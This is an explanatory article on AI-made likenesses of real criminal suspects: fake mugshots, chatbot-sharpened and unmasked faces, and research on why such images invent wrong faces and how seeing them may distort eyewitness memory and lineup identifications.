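# AI-generated likenesses of real criminal suspects in public circulation

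## Suspects, witnesses and the kinds of AI-made image that depict them

A synthetic likeness is an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and presented as showing a particular real person, named or not. In 2025 and 2026, such images repeatedly showed people whom police suspected of crimes. Anonymous social media pages, newspapers, police forces and the White House published them.

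In February 2026, several Facebook pages run from Vietnam falsely announced the capture of Dezi Freeman. Police in the Australian state of Victoria had been hunting him since August 2025, when, they say, he shot dead two officers who had come to search his home. One AI-generated image showed him in an orange jumpsuit against a height chart, with a claim that police had arrested him fifteen minutes earlier. Lee (2026), in *Arrest photos of fugitive Dezi are AI-generated fakes*, noted for the news agency AAP's fact-checking service that the numbers on the chart were jumbled and that Victorian police photograph detainees in their own clothes. The posts also included three stills of officers seizing a different man, from footage shot in South Australia in 2020. Six weeks later, police found Freeman at a rural property and shot him dead after a stand-off of several hours (Victoria Police, *Seven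 warrants executed in Victoria and NSW*, 2026), so he was never tried.

### Suspect, accused and culprit

A suspect is someone police think committed a crime. An accused person is someone the authorities have charged with it. The culprit is the person who actually did it, and may be neither a suspect nor accused.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, which governs prosecutions in England and Wales, distinguishes a suspect from a "defendant", who faces a charge or summons, and from an "offender", who has admitted guilt or been found guilty by a court. Prosecutors there ordinarily bring a charge when they judge a conviction more likely than not, but a court may convict only if it is sure. Some of the accused will therefore be innocent even when everyone follows the rules. "Culprit" means the person who actually committed the crime, so a wrongly convicted offender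 is not the culprit.

These differences affect harm because a picture can lead viewers to treat a suspect as a convict when no official has decided anything. Full Fact's *Fake Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor mugshot circulates following arrest* describes such a case. Police had arrested the former prince, but Thames Valley Police told Full Fact that it releases custody photographs only of defendants who receive an immediate prison sentence, so a mugshot released by that force would imply a conviction.

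Clothing and restraints have a similar effect. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/343* (2016), on the presumption of innocence, advise authorities not to present suspects in handcuffs unless the case requires it, or in prison clothes where they can avoid it, because both give an impression of guilt. They allow police to release video so that the public can help identify an alleged perpetrator. The directive applies to public authorities, not to a Facebook page in another country, but the maker of the Freeman mugshot chose the kind of clothing the recitals advise against.

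### Five kinds of image

The images differ in what their makers start with and in how much the software has to invent.

An enhanced photograph is a blurred or small picture to which software has added detail that the original lacks. PolitiFact reported that a user had used the chatbot Grok to make one of the suspect in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and that a Utah sheriff's office shared it.

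Unmasking means using AI to fill in the part of a face that a mask or other covering hides. Internet users did this to a picture of a masked US immigration officer, and the invented face helped others misidentify the officer as the newspaper publisher Steve Grove, according to CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings*.

Some images of suspects are made by altering a usable photograph of a real arrest. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House posted a version of civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest photograph altered to make her appear to be crying.

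Some images show a wholly fabricated scene that no camera recorded. Examples include the Freeman mugshots and a picture of the online personalities Andrew and Tristan Tate leaving a Miami courthouse in handcuffs and beige jumpsuits, which Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Andrew and Tristan Tate Leaving U.S. District Court* (2026) debunked. The brothers were in federal detention in Miami at the time, so the scene was false but their custody was real.

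The remaining kind is a photorealistic rendering of a witness's description. Police have long published composites, pictures of a culprit that an artist or a computer program makes from a witness's memory. In Goodyear, Arizona, officers now use ChatGPT to turn such a sketch into something like a photograph, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025).

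Some images don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. Police in League City, Texas, used the design software Canva on a theft suspect's blurry booking photograph, and a sergeant insisted that the aim was to make the picture clearer, not to change the woman's looks (ABC13, *League City police to review policies*). The intent was enhancement, but whether the image was also an alteration depends on how much the new face differs from hers.

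### Wrong face and false depiction

An AI-made image of a suspect can be untrue in two ways. It can show the wrong face, when someone presents it as the suspect and the face is not the suspect's, or it can be a false depiction, when the face is right but the expression, act or scene is invented. The kind of image is a fair guide to which fault to expect.

| Kind of image | What the maker starts with | What the software supplies | Usual fault |
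|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced photograph | A blurred or small picture of the suspect | Facial detail | Wrong face |
| Unmasked face | A picture of a covered face | The hidden part | Wrong face |
| Altered arrest photograph | A usable picture of the person | A new expression, object or setting | False depiction |
| Fabricated scene | Other pictures of the person | The whole event | False depiction |
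| Rendering of a description | A witness's words, or a composite | A complete photographic face | Wrong face |

When a clear picture of the person exists, the maker has no need to invent a face and usually changes something else. Without one, the software must produce a face from very little information, and there is no reason to expect it to be the right one. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police in Saskatchewan disowned an AI image that somebody had made from a police artist's sketch because it did not match witnesses' descriptions, the radio station CJWW reported.

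An altered arrest photograph would normally be a false depiction, but it can instead show the wrong face. In September 2026 the *New York Post* posted on X what it presented as the mugshot of a woman arrested for shoplifting in Minnesota, who had attracted attention for her resemblance to the singer Jennifer Lopez. Lead Stories' *FAKE Mugshot Resembling Jennifer Lopez Does NOT Show Minnesota Woman* (2026) found that the picture was an AI-made version in which the woman looked more like Lopez than she really does. The newspaper's own article used the genuine mugshot.

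A false depiction harms the person it shows, while a wrong face can harm anyone who looks like it and sends the public looking for somebody who does not exist. After a news blog in Belize posted an "enhanced" picture of a supposed murder suspect, a police spokeswoman warned that it endangered innocent people because the real suspect looked nothing like it, according to Greater Belize Media's *Police Slam 'Reckless' AI Suspect Post Amid Funez Murder Investigation*.

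These images also call for different checks. Fact-checkers exposed the Minnesota picture by getting the real mugshot from the sheriff and noticing that the fake lacked the woman's lip and nose piercings. Comparing faces would not have exposed the Tate picture, because its faces were accurate. Fact-checkers relied instead on a court order banning photography in the building and an invisible watermark linking the image to Google's AI.

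### Three hard cases

The term "false depiction" is best kept for images that a reasonable viewer could mistake for a photograph. A caricature of an accused man in a prison cell meets the letter of the definition, because it puts his face in an invented scene, but nobody takes it for a record of an event. Though it can be cruel and can express the view that he is guilty, it does not give viewers a false memory of having seen him in a cell. The White House had published cartoonish AI pictures for some time, but a realistic one raised new alarm, as Fortune noted.

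Labels are less consistently useful. When an image shows something false, a good label can let viewers know exactly what to disregard. The altered Levy Armstrong picture now has a disclaimer on X explaining that the distress is not real, according to the Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo*. A wrong face is harder to correct with a label. The Utah sheriff's office edited its post to say, correctly, that the picture of the Kirk suspect appeared to be an AI enhancement, but viewers who read the notice still could not tell which features to ignore.

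Another kind of image is the accurate portrait. AI can now make a picture of a known person that passes for a photograph. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT photographs of 100 celebrities and had it produce a new picture of each in a different pose. They then asked 115 people whether individual pictures were real or computer-generated. The participants were right 52% of the time, which is about chance, and the researchers estimated that they recognised only 32% of the synthetic pictures. Knowing a celebrity's face well made people better at recognising genuine photographs but slightly worse at spotting synthetic ones. In a further experiment, which provided two genuine photographs for comparison, the detection rate for synthetic pictures rose to 56%.

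A neutral portrait of that quality shows the right face, and its only untruth is the suggestion that a camera took it. Adding a height chart behind the same head makes it a fake mugshot. Calling such a portrait accurate is also difficult in practice, because each picture in the experiment was made from a good photograph of the celebrity. Police who have a good photograph of a suspect can publish that instead, and without one they cannot know whether the portrait is accurate. The experiment also tested whether people could spot a synthetic picture, not whether a stranger could use one to recognise its subject in the street.

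### How a lineup works

Much of the evidence on what such pictures might do to witnesses comes from experiments with lineups. In a lineup, police place the suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent, and ask the witness whether the culprit is there. Lineups are now seldom held in person. In a national survey of US police agencies cited by Fitzgerald, Price and Valentine (2018) in *Eyewitness Identification*, 94% used photographs and 21% used live lineups. Police in England and Wales normally show short video clips, while live lineups remain the usual practice in South Africa. The witness may see everyone at once (a simultaneous lineup) or one person at a time (a sequential one). Researchers recommend that the officer in charge not know which member is the suspect, to avoid giving the witness hints.

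Lineup fillers are there to absorb guesses. If a witness picks a filler, police know it is a mistake and nobody is in danger of arrest. Picking an innocent suspect seems to confirm what police already believed, which is why Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, call it the dangerous error. Witnesses often guess. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* cites a study of 1,039 real lineups in which about 40% of all identifications were of fillers, and reports that false identifications occurred in 63% of the cases in which DNA later cleared a convicted person.

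The fillers in a lineup protect an innocent suspect only if they match the witness's description as well as the suspect does. Otherwise the lineup is biased because the suspect stands out, and witnesses are more likely to pick the suspect, whether guilty or innocent.

Police may never learn for certain whether a witness to a real crime was right. Experimenters know who the "culprit" is because they chose the person their participants saw, so they can build target-present lineups, which contain the culprit, and target-absent lineups, which do not.

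| Witness's decision | Target-present lineup | Target-absent lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | Correct identification | False identification |
| Picks a filler | Error, but police know it | Error, but police know it |
| Picks nobody | Miss | Correct rejection |

A sound experiment needs both target-present and target-absent lineups. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that correct identifications may rise only because witnesses have become more willing to choose someone, and only target-absent lineups can reveal that.

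Many experiments do not designate an innocent suspect in the target-absent lineup. Researchers then estimate the risk to an innocent suspect by dividing the proportion of witnesses who picked anyone by the number of lineup members, assuming that the lineup is fair and each face is equally likely to be picked by mistake. Using this method, *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* reports an estimated risk of 4.9% in lineups of six and 3.4% in lineups of twelve, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for lineups of six implies that about 29% of witnesses picked someone when every choice was wrong.

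AI-made faces have also entered lineups as fillers. In *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026) generated fillers that shared a suspect's age, sex and ethnicity. In a study with more than 450 participants, the suspect did not stand out from these fillers but could still be picked out. The fillers depict no real person, so they are not synthetic likenesses.

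### Where harm can arise

A witness who sees an AI-generated picture of a suspect online may later choose the lineup member who resembles the picture. This worry is much older than AI. British government guidance, which Fitzgerald and colleagues quote, held that showing a witness the suspect's photograph before an identification parade would considerably weaken the evidence, even if no mistake followed. That guidance dealt with genuine photographs, whereas an AI-generated picture with the wrong face may lead the witness to remember someone other than the suspect.

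AI-made images may also affect jurors, and for them false depictions are the greater concern. A jury should decide based on the evidence at trial. If a juror has already seen a false image of the accused in tears or in a prison jumpsuit, no witness will testify to what it shows, so lawyers cannot challenge it through cross-examination. Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of influence with ordinary news coverage, so applying their findings to AI images is an inference.

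AI-made images can damage a person's reputation without a witness or a trial, even if police never arrested that person. After Freeman's death, similar pages turned to his 20-year-old son and published pictures of his supposed arrest, including a mugshot with another jumbled height chart. Lee (2026) established in *Foreign disinformation pages exploit Dezi Freeman case* that police had arrested two of Freeman's associates, neither of them a relative. One of the pictures of the son appeared to be based on news footage from the previous September, in which he wore the same hoodie and cap.

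## Why sharpening or unmasking a photograph invents a face

Enhanced and unmasked pictures tend to show the wrong face because the original photograph does not contain enough information to determine the right one. A better program makes a more convincing face, but it cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

### One small picture fits many faces

Suppose a security camera records a face in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and a program enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024. Each original pixel becomes a block of 4,096 pixels. The original pixel holds roughly the average colour of that block and nothing about how the colour varies inside it. The corner of an eye, a scar and a patch of shadowed skin can all produce the same pixel value.

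Four grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, can average 100 in 8,752,741 ways, such as all four at 100, or two at 0 and two at 200. Over a whole picture, most of the arrangements that fit these averages would look like static. A program that has learned what faces look like can rule those out, but a vast number of realistic faces remain. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, called the problem "ill-posed", meaning that it has no unique solution, and noted that the number of sharp images fitting a small one grows exponentially with the enlargement.

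Researchers had usually trained enlargement programs to get each pixel as close as possible to the real one, and the results were smeared. Menon and colleagues explained why mathematically. A program scored on squared error does best by returning a weighted average of all the realistic faces that fit the small picture, so features that differ among those faces, such as noses, come out blurry. Their program, PULSE, has to return one of those faces instead.

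PULSE avoids the averaging. It relies on a generative model, a program that has learned from a large collection of photographs to produce new faces. Each face the model can produce corresponds to a list of numbers. PULSE starts with one such list, generates the face, shrinks it and measures how far the result is from the small picture. It then adjusts the numbers and repeats, until

‖DS(X) − S‖ ≤ ε

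S is the small picture, X is the sharp face, DS is the shrinking step and ε is a small tolerance. The final face is crisp and realistic, and it shrinks to the original. But the condition does not refer to the person in front of the camera, and any other realistic face that shrinks to S also satisfies it. Menon and colleagues printed several visibly different faces that PULSE had made from a single small picture.

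Duke University researchers said that their face-sharpening program generated plausible faces that do not exist, and that it could not turn an unrecognisable security-camera photograph into a clear image of a real person, according to the university's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020).

People now mostly use general-purpose chatbots to enhance photographs. A chatbot takes a photograph and a written request and generates a new picture, which would not necessarily match the original if shrunk back down. In September 2026, Auckland police posted a photograph of a recovered Fender bass worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars, and commenters mocked them because the headstock carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. The shop's manager said that police had thought the picture too blurry and had used AI to improve it, according to News Wire's *Police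 used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). A Squier logo is plausible on a bass of that shape, but anyone who knew the instrument could tell that it was wrong, whereas people looking at an enhanced photograph of a stranger cannot check the face in this way.

Unmasking is even harder than sharpening. A blurred region limits the possible faces, because the new detail should average out to the old colours. A mask leaves no pixels of the mouth or chin, so the software must infer them from the eyes, the forehead and whatever outline shows through the cloth. People with similar eyes can have very different chins, so the output is a typical lower face for someone with that upper face, and what counts as typical depends on the training photographs.

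### The pictures of the Charlie Kirk suspect

A gunman killed Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. The next day the FBI released two photographs from a security camera in a stairwell and asked the public to help identify a "person of interest". It released six images before the arrest, and DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) noted that only one showed the face from the front. The man was wearing a cap and sunglasses, which would have hidden much of his face even in a sharp photograph.

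Several X users asked Grok to enhance the pictures that same day. PolitiFact found that Grok's version showed a different person, changed the shape of the sunglasses, and turned the shirt's design, a US flag with what looked like an eagle, into a white patch of random shapes. When a user asked for still better quality, Grok produced an image of a man who resembled the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. CBS News found another version in which the man looked far older than the 22-year-old whom police later arrested.

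One X account posted a crisp video of the suspect as if the FBI had released it. Miller (2025), in *FBI Did NOT Release This High-Resolution Video*, compared it with the genuine footage and found a rounder face, rounder shoulders and an invented T-shirt graphic. The soundtrack had what sounded like hard shoes on a hard floor, but the real suspect appeared to be wearing sneakers. The person who posted the video admitted it was AI-generated but maintained that it helped "enhance" the real pictures.

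The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of the Grok images, with Grok's watermark still on it, as a "much clearer image of the suspect" than those in the media. According to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and the image shows a watch on the man's left wrist that appears in no FBI photograph. DW found that his eyes sat at a different level and that a person in black trousers had appeared behind him. These changes go well beyond sharpening. Because of the extra person, shrinking the image would not reproduce the FBI's photograph, so it fails even the test that PULSE's faces pass.

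The office kept the post up even after adding its notice about AI, telling a commenter that government agencies are discouraged from deleting posts. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who runs the Center on Police and AI, told FOX 13 News that the office probably had an obligation to delete it, because people would now be looking for somebody else. He also feared that someone who knew the real suspect might not call the police if the man did not match the picture everyone was sharing. FOX 13 News reported no case of a lost tip.

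Police announced the arrest of Tyler Robinson on 12 September and released his mugshot. Social media users put it next to the Grok picture and concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man. One TikTok post listed differences in the mouth, chin, nose and lips. The differences were real, but they showed only that Grok had invented a face. *Here's what unfolded in court* (Babineau and Tucker, 2026) reports that a judge has since sent the case to trial and that Robinson has pleaded not guilty. The Grok picture has no bearing on whether he is the culprit, but it gave people a reason to doubt the arrest.

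Social media users claimed that the woman in a deposition video of Ghislaine Maxwell, the convicted associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, was someone else. They had compared other photographs with an AI-sharpened still from the video, which was distant and low-quality. The image-forensics researcher Hany Farid attributed the differences to a combination of optical distortion and detail invented by the sharpening, the International Documentary Association reported.

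Police were still making such images a year after the Kirk case. In September 2026 the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-altered picture his office had posted to help identify people connected with a break-in at a speedway. He also announced that the office would stop using AI on photographs of suspects (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*).

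### How close an unmasked face comes to the real one

The Kirk images show that enhancement can go badly wrong, but not how often. Cooper and Farid (2026), both at Dartmouth College, measured how often unmasking goes wrong. The Steve Grove mix-up over a masked immigration officer prompted their study.

The study used three sets of real photographs. The first had one picture each of 400 people, half of them women, split equally among Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian faces. The second had two pictures each of 100 people, taken in different places, poses and lighting. The third had two pictures each of 91 US senators, a news photograph in a face mask and an official portrait without one.

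The researchers cut away everything below the bridge of the nose in the first set of faces and asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok to return the full face. Grok had no interface for automating the work, so they ran only 80 of the 400 faces through it, by hand. They then gave the masked senators to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked for a realistic reconstruction of the face under the mask.

They scored the results with ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system that converts a face into a list of 512 numbers. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. They used pairs of genuine photographs as baselines.

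| What Cooper and Farid compared | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Two people of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Half-face completed by Gemini, and the original | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Half-face completed by Grok, and the original | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Half-face completed by ChatGPT, and the original | 0.34 | 0.10 |
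| Senator unmasked by ChatGPT, and the official portrait | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator unmasked by Gemini, and the official portrait | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The unmasked faces resemble their owners much more than a stranger would, which makes sense because the software copied or closely followed the visible half of each face. But they resemble their owners much less than a second photograph of the same person would.

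Image generators produce a different result each time, so Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times. The similarity to the real portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with a mean of 0.42. Gemini's 100 attempts ranged from 0.21 to 0.36, with a mean of 0.28. Someone who posts an unmasked face online has usually generated only one of many possible versions, and cannot tell whether it is a good likeness without already knowing the person.

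Face recognition systems declare a match when the similarity score between two images reaches a threshold. The false match rate is how often the system accepts two different people as one, and the non-match rate is how often it rejects two images of the same person. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the non-match rate. Cooper and Farid set thresholds for five false match rates and counted how many of the unmasked senators the system failed to match to their own portraits. They repeated the test with a newer system, AdaFace. The last column below multiplies each false match rate by 10 million to estimate the false matches in a search of a database that size.

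| False match rate | Non-match rate, genuine pairs (ArcFace) | Non-match rate, unmasked (ArcFace) | Non-match rate, unmasked (AdaFace) | Wrong people returned from 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000% | 17.3% | 13.7% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 28.6% | 23.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.0006% | 40.7% | 33.8% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0049% | 52.3% | 44.5% | 10 |

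When both photographs are genuine, the strictest setting causes almost no extra missed matches. When one is a digitally unmasked face, a system set to a false match rate of one in a million still returns about ten wrong people from a database of 10 million, and it misses the right person 52.3% of the time. Over many such searches, only about one returned name in 22 would be correct. If the threshold is loosened until the system misses the right person only 8.1% of the time, it returns 100,000 wrong people.

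This calculation assumes that the masked person is in the database. If not, every name returned is wrong. It also assumes that the false match rate holds for every comparison, which may not be true. Cooper and Farid derived the rate from people of the same gender and race, who are easier to confuse than the mixed population of a real database, so the true number of wrong people could be lower. It could also be higher, because they used genuine photographs and did not measure how often an unmasked face matches a stranger. A face that the software has filled in with typical features could resemble more strangers than a real one does.

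The one-in-a-million threshold is also an extrapolation. If the eight groups by gender and race were equal in size, 400 faces would yield 9,800 same-group pairs, far too few to observe an event that rare. Cooper and Farid fitted a bell curve to the scores and took the threshold from its tail. From their rounded figures, the threshold is about 0.42, which is also the average score of ChatGPT's 100 attempts at the one senator. At that threshold, roughly half of the attempts on the same masked photograph would match the senator.

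Cooper and Farid note that in the half-face test, the completed picture had the same pose and lighting as the original, which may have raised the scores. However, removing the whole lower face is a harsher test than a mask, which can reveal the outline of the jaw. Senators are famous and their faces may have been in the training data, so results for an unknown officer could be worse. Better models may do better, but programs built specially to reconstruct covered faces have also had trouble, and Cooper and Farid think the difficulty comes more from the nature of the problem than from how powerful the model is.

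### When enhancement helps a machine

Some studies have found that enhancement improves face recognition, in one case by a large margin. In *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) used two photographs of each of 3,000 people and damaged one from each pair in seven ways, including blur, noise and heavy compression. They repaired the damaged pictures with Flux, an image generator they had adapted for faces and instructed to preserve identity. ArcFace, a face recognition model, matched 29.1% of the pictures before the repair and 84.5% after it. For one kind of blur, the rate rose from 4.8% to 90.5%.

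If those numbers hold, the generator was recovering real information, which is possible because the damage was moderate. Even the most reduced images kept one pixel in 36, compared with one in 4,096 in the example above. Blur also spreads information around without deleting all of it, whereas a mask deletes it.

The size of the gain is less certain. Every rate the paper gives for a particular kind of damage is a multiple of 1/21 (4.8%, 9.5%, 52.4%, 71.4% and so on), which would be very unlikely if each rested on 3,000 faces. Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that they damaged good photographs artificially, that real evidence often has several faults at once, and that they tested only one recognition system. Dubai Police funded the work and employed three of the five researchers.

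*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) reports more mixed results, using 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. In each test, a facial recognition system was given one picture and had to find the same person among six others, five of which were the most similar pictures of other people. ArcFace succeeded 89.5% of the time. When every candidate picture was first run through software that turned the head to face forward and then sharpened the image, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 77.8%, and that of FaceNet, an older system, fell from 73.0% to 68.7%. Another method of turning the head, which builds a three-dimensional model of the face, cut ArcFace's accuracy to 43.4%.

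Restoration did help when Norman and Farid applied it only to pictures on which the system was likely to fail. They trained a classifier to predict those failures and report 92.8% accuracy for this selective approach. That figure looks like an upper limit, because it seems to assume that the classifier catches every failure. Restoration repaired 31.9% of the failed tests, and repairing that share of the 10.5% that fail adds just over three points, which is the whole reported gain. But the classifier caught only 51.8% of failures. In their detailed test, restoration turned 221 failures into successes and 31 successes into failures among the 3,470 pictures that the classifier had flagged. The gain is small and depends on leaving most pictures unrestored.

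### Why a better match does not make a picture fit to publish

These studies measured how well software finds a person whose photograph is already in a gallery, a stored collection of pictures of known people. The enhanced picture is only a search query. The search returns genuine photographs, and an examiner can compare each one with the original, unenhanced image and reject it if it doesn't match. Even a poor enhancement may be useful in this kind of search.

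When police publish the picture, viewers see only the invented face. They compare it from memory with people they know, and may send in the name of someone whose only link to the crime is a resemblance to that face.

The tests are also easier than they sound, because the right person was always among the candidates. A reconstructed face can be a poor likeness and still look more like the right person than like a handful of others. Cooper and Farid's unmasked images of senators had similarity scores of about 0.4 with the senators' own portraits, while strangers averaged 0.04. ArcFace would usually pick the right person out of six people chosen at random, but in a pool of 10 million, at the strictest setting, it would miss the right person more than half the time. The public's situation is closer to the second case, and people have no similarity score to show them that a match is weak.

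Sharpening that helps face-recognition software does not necessarily help people. In *Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?*, Velan, Fontani and colleagues (2022) shrank photographs of 30 celebrities to 20 or 32 pixels square. They then enlarged them eightfold, either with an AI program or with bicubic interpolation, an ordinary method that smooths between existing pixels and adds no new features. Each of 135 volunteers saw half of the faces in one form and half in the other, and typed in the names. The researchers excluded nine people who gave joke or blank answers. The AI versions looked much better, but on average people recognised them about one percentage point less often.

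Results varied widely around the average. The AI version raised recognition of Bruce Willis by 32 points, but lowered it by 20 for Morgan Freeman and by 25 for Hillary Clinton, whom it had made look younger. Velan and colleagues suggest that such programs make faces more typical and so remove the distinctive features people use to recognise each other. In an investigation, nobody could know in advance whether the program would make a suspect easier or harder to recognise.

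That experiment used programs from 2020 and 2021, and today's image generators might do better or might only produce more convincing images of the wrong person. Three of the four researchers worked for Amped Software, which sells image-analysis tools to police forces. The volunteers were looking for famous faces they knew well, so they are a fair model of a suspect's friends and relatives but a poor one of passers-by.

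Forensic practice already separates searching from identifying. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*, a January 2026 reference document on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, urges "extreme caution" about running an AI-processed face through a recognition system. It allows that doing so may bring the right person into the list of candidates, but says that anyone deciding whether a candidate is a possible match must compare that candidate with the original image, not the AI version. In one of its examples, a frame from a security camera brought up the right person's mugshot with a low score. After software enlarged and sharpened the frame, the right person no longer appeared in the list, and the shape of the mouth had visibly changed.

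The document is for people who operate recognition systems, and its main safeguard works only if they have the original. Police who post only the enhanced version deny the public that safeguard. They could publish the original alone, or at least next to the enhancement, but a reader who sees both will look harder at the clear one.

Courts have faced the same problem with video. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man accused of three murders wanted to show jurors an AI-enhanced copy of a bystander's phone recording, which had 16 times as many pixels as the original. The Washington State judge refused because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

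## How seeing a face after a crime changes a witness's memory

Invented faces that circulate publicly also reach witnesses, and could disturb their memory of the culprit before police ask them to view a lineup. Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020), in *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, refer to hundreds of studies since the 1970s showing that misleading words and leading questions can damage people's memory of an event or of someone's appearance. Far fewer researchers have tested pictures of faces, and they nearly always used ordinary photographs or police composites, so applying their results to AI-made images is an inference.

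### Four terms and one witness

Suppose a man robs a pharmacy on Monday and the pharmacist sees his face. On Tuesday a friend sends her a sharp portrait that is spreading online with the caption "the pharmacy robber". Somebody made it by asking a chatbot to enhance a blurred security camera frame, but the face is not the robber's. The following week, police show her a lineup.

Post-event information is anything a witness learns about a crime after seeing it. For the pharmacist, that includes the portrait, the caption and whatever her friend wrote. True information counts too, such as a genuine photograph of the robber.

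The pharmacist makes a source error if she remembers something accurately but is mistaken about where she saw it. For example, she might remember the narrow chin of the man in the portrait and tell police that the robber had one. Sporer and colleagues point out that a picture can have an advantage over the real face because the witness saw it more recently and may have looked at it many times.

Unconscious transference is a source error in which a witness mistakes a face seen in one setting for the face seen at the crime. Suppose a pharmacist is robbed and later sees an AI-generated portrait of the suspect. If one man in the lineup looks like the portrait, he will seem familiar, and she may conclude that he robbed her. She could make the same mistake about a customer who had queued in the shop that morning. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the victim of a home invasion in Chilliwack, Canada,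 who identified one lineup member by his facial features and another because he was familiar from a different context.

A witness can make this error even about someone they know. *False Memories of Familiar Faces*, which reports experiments on how people remember where they have seen a face, cites the case of Dewey and Gerald Davis. Courts wrongly convicted both men of abduction and sexual offences after they were accused by a family friend who knew their names and why they were familiar.

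The commitment effect is the tendency to choose again a person one has already picked out. If the pharmacist answered her friend's message with "that's him", she may pick the same man at the lineup, whether or not she was right. This can happen even if her memory of the robber has not changed. Police can look for commitment by asking what she wrote to her friend, but she cannot tell them about an unconscious transference because she does not know it happened.

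Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. According to Deering, Colloff and colleagues (2024), in *Does presenting perpetrator and innocent suspect faces from different facial angles influence...*, some think misleading information weakens or overwrites it. Others think both memories survive, but the witness has trouble finding the right one or telling which is which. If both survive, a good interview might still recover the culprit's face.

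### When a wrong face hides the culprit

Police who have no suspect sometimes ask a witness to look through mugshots. *Mugshot Exposure Effects* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and Penrod, 2006) combined 32 independent tests of whether this makes the witness less accurate at a later lineup. Witnesses who had looked at mugshots made fewer correct decisions and more false identifications, and the effect on false identifications was larger. Both effects depended heavily on whether the witness had picked someone from the mugshots, as expected from the commitment effect.

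They also found an exception when the culprit was not among the mugshots and nobody from the mugshots appeared in the lineup. In that case, looking at the mugshots did not significantly reduce correct identifications. The pharmacist seems to be in that position. Her portrait does not show the real robber, and the man it does show does not exist, so he cannot be in the lineup. If the exception covered her case, the portrait would do little harm.

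Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Detectives*, got a very different result. Their 285 participants watched a film of about 30 seconds in which a man steals a handbag from a bar stool. After a 15-to-20-minute survey, some of them searched a mock social media site for the thief among 14 people, seven of them men, who had shown interest in the event where the theft took place. One profile belonged to either the actor who had played the thief or a lookalike, depending on the version of the site. A control group did not see the site.

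Seven or eight days later, participants looked at six photographs and said whether the thief was among them. For 149 of them, he was:

| What participants saw after the film | Picked the culprit | Picked someone else | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookalike's profile | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| The culprit's profile | 45% | 24% | 31% |
| No social media site | 45% | 21% | 34% |

More than half of the people who had seen the lookalike said that the thief was not in this lineup. They may have been searching for the lookalike's face from the website, which was not there. Only five of the 45 picked the culprit, none with high confidence. Viewing the website could therefore do harm, and it brought no measurable benefit even to people who saw the culprit's own profile.

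Elphick and colleagues describe the drop as dramatic compared with earlier research, but there are reasons to be cautious about its size. They used one thief and one lookalike, so something peculiar to those two faces could explain the result. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought they had found the thief on the site, so nobody can tell how many had committed to the lookalike. The lineup was also weaker than it looked, since 73 other people who tried to choose the culprit from a verbal description alone picked two of the fillers more often than him. Finally, 24% of participants in the first session did not return for the second.

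Experiments with composites show a similar but less consistent effect. Participants see a culprit, then a composite that another person built, and then a lineup. Sporer and colleagues reviewed ten such experiments. On average, participants identified the culprit 38% of the time after seeing a misleading composite, and 52% of the time after seeing an accurate one or none. The largest drop came in an experiment by Wells, Charman and Olson (2005), whose participants studied a photograph of a face for three minutes. Two days later, 84% of the control group picked the face out of a lineup, compared with 44% of those who had also seen someone else's composite. However, an experiment by Dekle (2006) found no significant effect, and in a 1994 experiment, participants who had seen a misleading composite did slightly better, but not significantly.

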